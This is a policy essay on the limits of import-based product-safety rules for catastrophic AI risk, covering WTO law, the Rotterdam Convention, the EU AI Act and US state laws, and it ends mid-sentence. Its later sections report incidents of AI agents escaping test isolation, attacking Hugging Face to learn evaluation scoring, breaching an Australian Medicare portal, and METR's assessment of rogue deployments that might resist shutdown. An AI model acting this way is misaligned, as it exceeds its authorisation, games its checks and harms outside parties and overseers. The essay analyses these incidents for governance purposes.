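# Catastrophic AI Risk Across Borders and the Limits of Import-Based Product Rules

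## What does product-safety equivalence assume about who is protected?

Product-safety law sets conditions that goods must meet before they can be sold in a country. Each government writes these rules for its own market, and trade agreements help governments accept one another's rules so that exporters don't have to repeat every test. This system assumes that danger enters a country through the goods sold there. A badly wired toaster from abroad can burn the household that bought it, and the government can prevent this by stopping the toaster at the border. But an artificial intelligence (AI) system that escapes its developer's control in one country could endanger people elsewhere who bought nothing and whose governments never let the system in. Several proposals for governing AI across borders still borrow from the product-safety model.

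Developers *train* a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's *weights*, until the model performs well on very large amounts of text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Release* means letting outsiders use the model, either through an online service, with the weights kept on the developer's own computers, or by publishing the weights. A model with published weights is an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run. *Internal deployment* means using an unreleased model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and a *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains one. *Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death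 or large-scale loss of human control.

### Each state chooses its level of protection

A state's *level of protection* is the amount of risk it chooses to tolerate inside its own territory. The choice is political, so one country may let shops sell raw-milk cheese while its neighbour bans it because it occasionally causes infections. Each state then writes product rules to reach its chosen level, and most of them take effect when a firm *places a product on the market*, meaning that it first makes the product available there. These rules are *importer-protective* because the state uses them to protect people in its own territory from products entering its market.

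The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members agree on the rules of trade, has written this idea into treaty law. Its *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, deals with food safety and with pests and diseases. The agreement covers measures that a member applies to prevent certain kinds of harm "within the territory of the Member". The "appropriate level" of protection is the level that member considers appropriate for life or health within its territory, which many members call the acceptable level of risk. For pests and diseases, even the risk assessment covers only whether the pest or disease will enter or spread in the importing country, and what would follow. The preamble expresses a wish to improve health in all member states, but the definitions that determine members' obligations refer to each member's own territory. The WTO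 Secretariat's introduction to the agreement also describes the problem as one of safe food for "your country's consumers", with each government deciding what counts as safe.

Members must base their measures on a risk assessment, avoid arbitrary distinctions that amount to discrimination, and restrict trade no more than their chosen level of protection requires. They may go beyond international standards if they have a scientific justification. These limits all protect exporters from protectionism disguised as safety regulation, but none gives a member grounds to complain that another tolerates too much risk at home.

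### Harmonization, equivalence and mutual recognition

Differences in countries' levels of protection and rules make trade expensive. One way governments can reduce this cost is *harmonization*, which means adopting the same rule. For example, *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Delev and Greaves Siew, 2024) describes how Australia and New Zealand aligned their food standards to a considerable extent under a joint agreement.

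*Equivalence* is an importing state's finding that different foreign rules achieve the level of protection it requires. Under Article 4 of the SPS Agreement, members "shall accept the sanitary or phytosanitary measures of other Members as equivalent" if the exporting member "objectively demonstrates" that its measures achieve the importing member's appropriate level of protection. The exporting member must also give the importing member reasonable access for inspection and testing. Suppose an importing country requires processors to cook pork to kill a parasite, while the exporting country has them freeze it. If the exporting country proves that freezing reduces the risk to the level the importing country requires, the importing country has to accept the frozen pork.

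For most other goods, including toasters, the relevant treaty is the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement). Its equivalence rule, Article 2.7, is weaker than the one in the SPS Agreement. Members "shall give positive consideration to accepting as equivalent technical regulations of other Members", provided they are satisfied that the foreign regulations adequately fulfil the objectives of their own. An exporter therefore has to persuade the importing government, whereas under the SPS Agreement it can, at least in principle, gain access to a market by proving equivalence.

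Under *mutual recognition*, states agree to accept each other's rules, tests or certificates. The European Union and the United States concluded such an agreement in 2017 on good manufacturing practice for medicines, which lets each side rely on the other's factory inspections. These agreements apply in both directions, whereas a finding of equivalence can be one-sided. They can also leave each country's rules as they are, because a laboratory in one country can test a product against another country's requirements.

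Countries have rarely recognized equivalence. Delev and Greaves Siew count only 36 recognition decisions under the SPS Agreement since 1995. They attribute this to the structure of Article 4, which in their view gives importing states a conditional right to refuse. The exporter carries the burden of proof, and regulators in the two countries may disagree about which evidence counts.

Lawyers also disagree about the standard an exporter must meet. In a dispute over Australian restrictions on salmon, the WTO's Appellate Body distinguished the level of protection a member sets from the measures it takes. On a strict reading of that ruling, an exporter could match everything the importer's own rules achieve and still be denied equivalence if neither country reaches the importer's declared level. Delev and Greaves Siew reject this reading and argue that the exporter need only do as well as the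 importer's own measures do. Guidance from the WTO's SPS Committee supports their view. The difference matters a good deal to a meat exporter but less to the question of who is protected, since both readings compare only the exporting and importing countries. A third country is considered only as a rival exporter, which can claim equal treatment if it offers equally good proof.

### What happens to goods made for export

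Export law gives a more direct test of whom the model protects, because it covers goods that a government considers unfit for its own people. Section 801(e) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 381(e)) exempts food, drugs, medical devices, tobacco products and cosmetics from the domestic rules on adulterated and misbranded goods if they match the foreign buyer's specifications, do not conflict with the destination country's laws, are labeled for export on the outside of the shipping package, and are not sold or offered for sale in the United States. The destination country does not have to approve the shipment, and if it has no law on the subject, the second condition is met automatically.

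Congress has made exceptions to the export exemption. Some medical devices, including banned ones, can be exported only if they qualify under a separate export section of the U.S. Code, or if the US health secretary finds that the export is not contrary to public health and safety and the destination country approves it. A firm cannot use the exemption for a new animal drug that the United States has banned. Drugs that lack a required US approval generally need authorization under the separate export section. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a plain-language summary, that section does not allow the export of a drug that presents an imminent hazard to public health in the United States or abroad. American law therefore sometimes protects foreigners from American exports, most clearly for medicines, though the general rule protects people in the United States.

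The Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers toasters, does not apply to goods that a firm makes and labels for export, unless they end up on the American market or the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, finds that exporting them presents "an unreasonable risk of injury to consumers within the United States". Danger to foreign buyers is not grounds for that finding. Congress later gave the foreign side some protection. Under a 1978 amendment, a firm must normally tell the Commission at least 30 days before it exports goods that break an American safety rule, and the Commission notifies the destination government. Since 2008 the Commission has also been able to block such a shipment unless the importing country has said that it accepts the goods. If that country has not replied within 30 days, the Commission decides what to do.

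The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty adopted in 1998 and in force since 2004, applies the same idea to hazardous chemicals. It has 167 parties. The convention lets each importing state decide whether to accept a listed chemical and obliges exporting states to respect that decision, but it does not ban trade in any chemical. The Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Annex III Chemicals* lists 57 substances under this procedure: 38 pesticides, 18 industrial chemicals and one that is both. A chemical is usually considered for listing after parties in at least two regions of the world ban or severely restrict it. The conference of all parties then decides whether to add it.

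Article 10 of the Rotterdam Convention, reproduced in the Secretariat's guidance on import responses, gives each party nine months to consent to imports of a newly listed chemical, refuse them or consent on conditions. When the pesticide carbosulfan was listed on 22 October 2025, for example, the Secretariat's *Listing of carbosulfan and fenthion formulations in Annex III* invited responses by 21 July 2026. A state that refuses must bar imports of the chemical from every source and stop its own firms from producing it for domestic use, so it cannot use a refusal to protect local manufacturers. The refusal does not restrict production for export.

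Article 11 of the Rotterdam Convention also requires the exporting state to make its exporters comply with each importing state's decision within six months (Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, 2014). If a party has given no decision, the exporting state must hold back shipments to it for one year unless the chemical is already registered there, the chemical has been used or imported there without a ban, or the importing government explicitly consents. Under Article 12, a state that bans or severely restricts a chemical at home must notify the importing state before the first export and again each calendar year. These rules give a country with no law of its own much more protection than section 801(e) does, but the importing state still decides only for its own territory.

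### Four assumptions about danger

These arrangements differ in detail, but they share four assumptions. Whether the assumptions hold for a risk that reaches everyone is a separate question.

1. Exposure comes through import. People face a product's danger when someone brings the product into their country, so a state that controls its market controls the danger.
2. Each state's level of protection is its own affair. A government that tolerates more risk exposes its own residents, and other governments have no stake in the choice.
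3. Comparing two regimes is enough. The importing state asks whether the exporting state's rules reach its own level; the rules of countries it buys nothing from do not affect its safety.
4. Authorities can withdraw a bad product. If a government has trusted rules that prove too weak, it can close its market and have the goods recalled. A party to the Rotterdam Convention, likewise, can change its answer on a chemical.

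### How the model reaches AI

Much current work treats differences in AI rules across borders as a trade problem. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) warns that governments are regulating AI differently and that this fragmentation will hurt trade opportunities, especially for smaller firms. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), written for the Montreal research centre CEIMIA, proposes "regulatory interoperability", meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between different bodies' rules. The proposal is meant to ease trade and lower barriers for new firms. It is also meant to stop companies that operate across borders from shopping around for a convenient regulator, an aim that goes somewhat beyond trade.

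Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2026) as a discussion paper for a parliamentary conference on the WTO. Benifei argues that the TBT Agreement is relevant wherever AI requirements work as technical regulations, standards or testing procedures, and that the WTO's services agreement is often a better fit for AI that customers use online. Benifei calls for compatible documentation, comparable audits and "pathways to recognize equivalent outcomes", which is close to the logic of Article 2.7, but does not want countries to harmonize their laws or lower their protections.

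The proposal closest to a product certificate comes from Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*. They cite international product-safety certification as a precedent and propose a machine-readable label that would travel with an AI system between jurisdictions. Its core entries cover bias, energy use and the origin of the training data, but not whether a model could help cause mass death or escape its developer's control. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that certifying AI is harder than certifying a company's security procedures, because a model may respond to new prompts in ways that nobody tested before certification. They expect the label to spread through purchasing, much as inventories of software components did in the United States after the federal government began requiring them from its suppliers.

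## Which AI harms stay in the importing country and which reach everyone?

Many AI harms fit the assumptions behind product rules well enough. If hiring software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the victims live where the employer is hiring, and their government can deal with both the employer and the seller. An engineered virus is different, because a country can catch it from people who have never heard of the AI model that helped design it. A regulator can place most harms between these two by answering three questions:

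1. Where does the harm fall? It may fall only on people in the country that let the AI system in, or on people elsewhere too.
2. Can the affected state block it, either at its border or through rules that it can enforce at home?
3. Can anyone reverse it afterwards? This means both ending people's exposure and repairing the damage.

A harm is *local* if it falls on the country that admitted the system and that country can block it. It is *global* if it can reach any country and the affected countries cannot block it. Whether a harm can be reversed determines how much a state risks by trusting a foreign regulator, but not whether the harm is local or global.

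### Oates's theorem and spillovers

The economic principle behind this sorting comes from the American economist Wallace Oates, whose book *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) dealt with which level of government should provide which public services. Under his *decentralization theorem*, letting each area choose its own level of a service is at least as good as giving every area the same level. According to *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025), local choice brings a gain when people want different things and those who want similar things live in the same places. The theorem assumes that the service costs the same whether a local or a central government provides it, with no economies of scale, and that there are no *spillovers*, meaning effects on people outside the area that made the choice.

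Let $W_i(x)$ be the net benefit to country $i$ of a safety rule of strictness $x$, and let $x_i$ be the strictness that maximizes it. For any common rule $\bar{x}$, $W_i(x_i) \ge W_i(\bar{x})$ in every country, so the total net benefit is at least as high when each country has its own best rule. Raw-milk cheese fits this model well because a country that bans it gains nothing by making its neighbour ban it too.

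The proof fails when harms cross borders, because each country's welfare then depends on other countries' rules as well as its own. Suppose two neighboring countries can each adopt a safety rule that costs 10 and prevents harm worth 8 at home and 8 next door. A government that considers only its own people won't adopt the rule, because the cost exceeds the benefit at home. If neither government adopts it, each country suffers harm worth 16, which it could have avoided at a cost of 10 if both had acted.

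A spillover does not by itself justify one uniform rule. *Optimal fiscal federalism*, which builds on Oates, describes a trade-off between the waste from central provision, which ignores local differences, and the waste from local provision, which ignores effects on neighbours. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that growing spillovers can strengthen the case for local choice where local governments would spend more than a central one, because residents benefit more from their neighbours' spending.

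*Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* offers a practical version of the principle, recommending that each service go to the lowest level of government whose territory contains its benefits and costs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies similar reasoning to AI and argues that regulators can control cross-border effects only if they coordinate as widely as the effects spread. No existing government covers enough territory to contain a harm that reaches everyone, so states would have to agree among themselves. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules, and can take a long time to negotiate.

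### Six cases

| Harm | Where it falls | Can the affected state block it? | Can anyone reverse it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Applicants where employers use it | Yes | Mostly | Local |
| Faulty medical device | Patients where hospitals use it | Yes | Exposure yes, injuries often not | Local |
| Election deepfake | Mainly voters in one country | Partly | The video yes, the vote rarely | Mixed |
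| AI-aided cyberattack | Any network the attacker can reach | Partly, through its own defences | Often, at a cost | Mixed |
| AI-aided biological attack | Potentially everyone, if contagious | No | No | Global |
| Loss of control of an advanced system | Potentially everyone | No | No | Global |

The hiring tool is the easiest case. Countries disagree about what counts as discrimination and how to prove it, so local rules bring the gain that Oates described. For instance, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widens an exception that lets companies process sensitive personal data where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. A country that values privacy more could refuse the exception without making Europeans less safe.

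Deaths caused by a faulty diagnostic device are irreversible, but the harm is still local because the patients' own government can demand proof of safety before hospitals buy the device and can end the exposure afterwards. Under the definitions in the EU's 2024 AI Act, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a *recall* returns a system to its provider, takes it out of service or disables it, while a *withdrawal* stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. These powers are weaker if the device runs on an open-weight model. A regulator can take the device out of hospitals, but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall the weights once a developer has released them.

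A *deepfake* is AI-made or AI-altered media that people could take for real. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video on social media falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform took it down after reports, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. The video misled mainly Irish voters, so the harm was local. Ireland can regulate platforms that operate there and punish residents who make such videos, but someone abroad can make one with a model that Ireland has banned. A country can seldom rerun an election that a deepfake has affected, even though a platform can delete the video in minutes.

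Cyberattacks are a mixed case for a different reason. An import ban does little to stop them, since the attacker can run the model in another country, but a country can still protect itself by fixing its software and isolating important networks. It is unclear how much this helps. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during one competition. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such tools. Most victims can restore their systems from backups, but they can't make stolen data secret again, and an attack on a hospital or power grid could kill people.

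With a contagious pathogen, the country where the attack starts matters little after a few weeks. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is also unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still holds attackers back. That uncertainty affects how likely an attack is, but not who would be exposed. A chemical weapon, or a pathogen that does not spread between people, would do most of its damage near the point of release. Even then, the victims' government could not have prevented the attack by refusing to import the model.

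Bengio and colleagues define *loss of control* as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In February 2026 they judged that the systems of the time could not yet do this. Five months later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers published accounts of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. These events fall well short of loss of control, but they show that an agent can affect people who never bought it.

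A slower version of the risk, which Bengio and colleagues call *passive* loss of control, occurs when people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens without any system escaping. It is harder to classify as local or global. A country could in principle limit it at home by keeping officials and doctors in charge of important decisions, so it is at least partly local.

### Sorting duties instead of products

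A single general-purpose model can screen job applications in Lyon and help someone on another continent design a pathogen. Regulators should therefore classify each duty, rather than the whole model, as local or global. A duty to check hiring decisions for bias can differ from country to country, while a duty to test whether the same model helps people make biological weapons protects people everywhere.

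The two kinds of duty also tend to fall on different companies. Schwab and colleagues explain that developers determine a model's capabilities during training, that every application built on the model inherits them, and that a regulator who examines one application cannot see all of those capabilities. An employer can check its own hiring results but is not equipped to find out whether the underlying model can explain how to make a virus more contagious.

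Schwab and colleagues studied current law in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer of their own, counting the European Union as one. Prohibitions in these jurisdictions deal with how people use AI systems nearly four times as often as with what the systems can do. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Even the EU sometimes deliberately leaves AI capabilities unrestricted. Its 2026 regulation bans certain AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, but a recital explains that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. This is reasonable for image generation, where the harm comes from particular uses and many other uses are innocent. The same approach to pathogen design would leave the dangerous capability in place, and anyone who obtained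 the model could use it against Europeans from anywhere. Such harm can also begin before a model is sold.

### How existing texts draw the line

The closest published match to this test is by Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They assess nine policy areas using four reasons for states to cooperate: effects across borders, firms moving to places with easier rules, uneven capacity to govern, and the need for rules that work together. They find strong benefits from international action on the following:

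- oversight of companies that supply computing power
- content provenance (records of where a picture or text came from)
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols

International governance has lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that worked on the paper, concludes in its summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, that these areas should stay national or need less international governance.

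Bias testing and dangerous-capability testing thus fall on the same sides as they did under the three questions. But the match is imperfect, because the need for compatible rules can justify cooperation on a purely local harm. For example, sellers of hiring software would save money if 20 countries accepted the same audit, even though a biased tool in one country hurts nobody in the other 19.

The EU's AI Act calls the most serious model risks *systemic risks*. Such a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. It must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.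 A pandemic would qualify because Europeans would fall ill too, but a disaster confined to other continents would qualify only if it also affected the Union market. Even this category therefore depends on effects within the EU, much as the SPS Agreement defines food risks by their effects in the importing country.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can follow voluntarily to comply with the Act, names four specific systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse counts towards calling a risk systemic, but the essential conditions are those in the Act, including the effect on the Union market. The code also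 lists non-discrimination among the concerns that developers must draw on when they look for further systemic risks.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" differently, to mean risks from the widespread use of AI across society. They discuss two, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. They put biological attacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. They also limit the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. They narrowed the scope to complement other assessments, so the omission is not evidence that those harms are local.

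The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that proposes an international compact on extreme AI risks, lists four risks very close to those in the EU code: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes these risks and calls the last one the most debated.

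Both lists seem to be based more on the severity of harms than on their reach across borders. Both include mass manipulation, although a campaign could ruin one country's election without affecting its neighbours. A government using either list to decide where it needs other countries' help would still have to work out whether it could block each harm itself.

### Can local failures add up to a global one?

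Qiao and colleagues describe AI risks as developing from isolated, local problems into ones that cross sectors and borders, with failures that accumulate and reinforce one another. On this view, it is complacent to treat a device fault or a biased tool as a local problem. Bengio and colleagues note that a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one flaw can cause failures in many places at once. Even models from separate developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

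Harm can be large in total without spilling across borders. If the same scanning software misses tumours in 40 countries, the toll may be terrible, but each country can end its own share by taking the software out of its hospitals, whether or not the others act. This holds as long as failures in one country don't cause or worsen harm in another. If banks in many countries relied on one model and it led them all to sell the same assets on the same day, the crash would also hurt countries whose banks had never used it.

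Dependence also weakens the reply. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing problems after deployment disrupts operations, so a health service that runs on a foreign model may be too dependent on it to switch it off. Governments would also have to notice the pattern in time. Schwab and colleagues found that the rules in the 20 jurisdictions they studied have no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, or to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. Sharing incident reports across borders would help governments notice such patterns, and each country could still write its own law on hiring.

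## Can an import rule reach harm that begins before a model is sold?

Most product rules apply only once a product is sold. By then the developer of a frontier model has trained it, tested it and often used it internally, and any of these activities can expose people in other countries to harm. An importing state has a *legal hold* on a model at a given stage if one of its own market rules applies to what the developer is doing then. Most countries have no legal hold until late in this process.

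| Stage | How a catastrophe could begin | Who would suffer | Importing state's legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model gains dangerous capabilities, or acts on outside systems while practising tasks | Potentially everyone | None, apart from early duties in the EU |
| Testing | An agent with lowered safeguards acts on real systems | Anyone whose systems it can reach | As for training |
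| Internal use | An agent working inside the company escapes its control | Potentially everyone | Almost none |
| Theft of weights | The thief runs the model without safeguards | Whomever the thief targets, or everyone | None over the thief |
| Limited access | A selected customer misuses the model or loses control of it | Potentially everyone | Only if a customer is in its territory |
| Public release | A user gets help with an attack | Potentially everyone | Yes, over the service offered at home |
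| Open-weight release | Anyone can strip out the safeguards | Potentially everyone | Over the publisher, but not over the copies |

These stages overlap. A developer may use an early version of a model internally while training continues, and someone could steal the weights at any time once they exist.

### Training and testing

A model that has learned how to make a virus more contagious harms nobody while it stays on the developer's computers. Training matters mainly because it determines what the model can do later. But developers also train models as agents by having them practise tasks on computers, and OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, has described security incidents that began during training. Some companies have committed to testing models during training and to halting development if a dangerous capability appears before the right protections are ready, according to *Common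 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An importing state cannot enforce these commitments through its market rules.

The best-documented incidents come from testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well agents running on several of its models, including an unreleased one, could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers who spent six days at OpenAI counted more than 70,000 messages and files from about five days. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, not to steal answers.

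OpenAI later disclosed that the incident had affected more outside organisations than it first reported. Besides Hugging Face, the models had reached customers' systems at other AI hosting services, according to *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber-intelligence agency, also published advice about the case. Both agencies were responding to a test that included a model nobody in their countries could buy.

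Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had similar incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In the most serious case, Fortune (2026) reported, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The company happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target.

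The tester may also work in a different country from the developer. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems in tests run by the Israeli firm Irregular, according to the OECD incident database entry *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's tests also involved American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, according to AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

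Tests can be riskier than ordinary use because evaluators sometimes lower a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, as OpenAI (2026) explained after two outside testers reported incidents. A country that had banned the finished product would still have been exposed to the test.

### Internal use and theft

Australia has already had a cross-border breach that involved no import. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent working on a request to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

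OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

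Australia could have set conditions on the OpenAI products sold there, but OpenAI had not put this agent on the Australian market. A country can also use criminal law against attacks on its computers from abroad, but prosecutors act after the damage is done and may need help from the developer's home country. The Australian government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports further cases from October's review of its models' behaviour. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and obtained restricted data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States, so Anthropic's home country was among those affected. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern's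 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These were minor intrusions. A catastrophe would require something closer to an agent that keeps running after its developer tries to stop it. METR looked for signs of this in February and March 2026, using the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments*, running without the company's permission, but could not have kept them running through a serious effort to shut them down. METR made that assessment before the July attack.

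A hostile government or criminal group that stole a model's weights and had enough computers could run the model without the developer's monitoring, and would have no reason to apply for permission to sell it. The importing state could at best require good security from the developer beforehand. Whether it has the power to do so for an unreleased model again depends on when its law begins to apply.

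### From selected customers to open weights

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could use it to secure their software, citing the model's hacking ability. This is safer than a public release, but import rules can bind the developer only in countries where it supplies the model. A country with no selected organisation also cannot use the model directly to find flaws in its own systems before similar models spread.

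Once a developer offers a model to the public, an importing state can require tests, demand information or order the company to stop offering the service there. Open-weight release makes these powers less effective, because no one can recall the copies and the publisher might not do business in that state. Some of the danger comes later, because open-weight models lag behind the most advanced models.

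### How far back does the EU AI Act reach?

The European Union imposes some duties on model developers before a model is sold, so it is the hardest test of the claim that import rules come too late.

The Act's basic trigger is still placing a model on the market. The amended text, compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever they are established. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A laboratory test that accidentally reaches the internet does not easily fit that definition.

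The Act nevertheless requires a provider to notify the European Commission when its model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to meet them if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches this threshold, or after learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the deadline can fall before training ends.

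Providers of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, including risks from development, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Developers that sign the voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to doing this work throughout the model's lifecycle, so they cannot leave all their risk assessment until just before launch.

These duties fit with Article 2(8) if they depend on the developer's plan to enter the EU market. Consider three developers:

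- One begins training in June and plans to launch in the EU the following March. It must notify the Commission once it knows the model will cross the threshold, and under the code it assesses risks and secures the weights while it is still working on the model.
- Another trains an equally capable model but intends to sell it only outside the EU. It owes the Commission no notification, even if a leak or a failed test could hurt Europeans just as badly.
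- A third sells an older model in the EU and keeps its newest one for internal research. Its duties for the older model do not automatically extend to the new one.

The third case matters most for internal deployment. Under a recital, a model used only for internal processes does not count as placed on the market if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exception might not cover a developer that relies heavily on an internal model to write code for its commercial products, but a developer that keeps a research prototype to itself has a good argument that it applies. The exception depends on what the model is used for, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

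The Act also covers some foreign providers and users of AI *systems* if people use the output in the EU, as the law firm Cooley notes. This helps when a company runs a hiring tool abroad and sends the results to a European client. It is much less clear that an intrusion into a European server counts as output that someone "uses" there. The duties for general-purpose models also depend on a separate provision about placing the model on the market.

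The same gap exists for models trained in the EU. A laboratory in Paris that trains a frontier model and never offers it to anyone can also rely on Article 2(8). The EU's main AI law therefore regulates even domestic developers mostly as sellers.

The 2026 amendments did not change this structure. The European Union's amending regulation entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It did not roll back any duty already in force, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since 2 August 2025. A year later the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, gained full powers to investigate and impose sanctions, according to the Luxembourg business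 federation FEDIL.

The amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This helps one regulator see both the model and the product. The threat of penalties gives any company that wants European customers some reason to answer the regulator's questions, but a developer with no European sales has less reason to do so.

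### Rules that bind the developer at home

A host state can regulate AI development before a sale, because the people, offices or computers involved are on its territory. The United States, where several frontier developers are based, has no comprehensive federal law that does this, but two of its states have passed laws that apply earlier than most market rules.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties do not depend on a sale to anyone in California. The developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use and explains how they secure unreleased weights. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk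 assessments to the state's emergency office, normally every three months.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The victims need not live in California. The definition therefore covers more people than the EU's test of a significant impact on the Union market, but it gives foreigners little power. The developer reports to Californian officials, and the law does not require it to warn the government of the country it has put at risk. For several kinds of incident, the duty to report also applies only if there is death or injury, so a breach like the one in Australia might not qualify.

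New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large frontier developers and normally gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Because the law covers development, it could apply to a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

Both laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Neither requires a licence to begin training, and a developer can comply with much of SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it. Congress has also tried to override state AI laws, so other countries cannot count on them to last.

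The federal government has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

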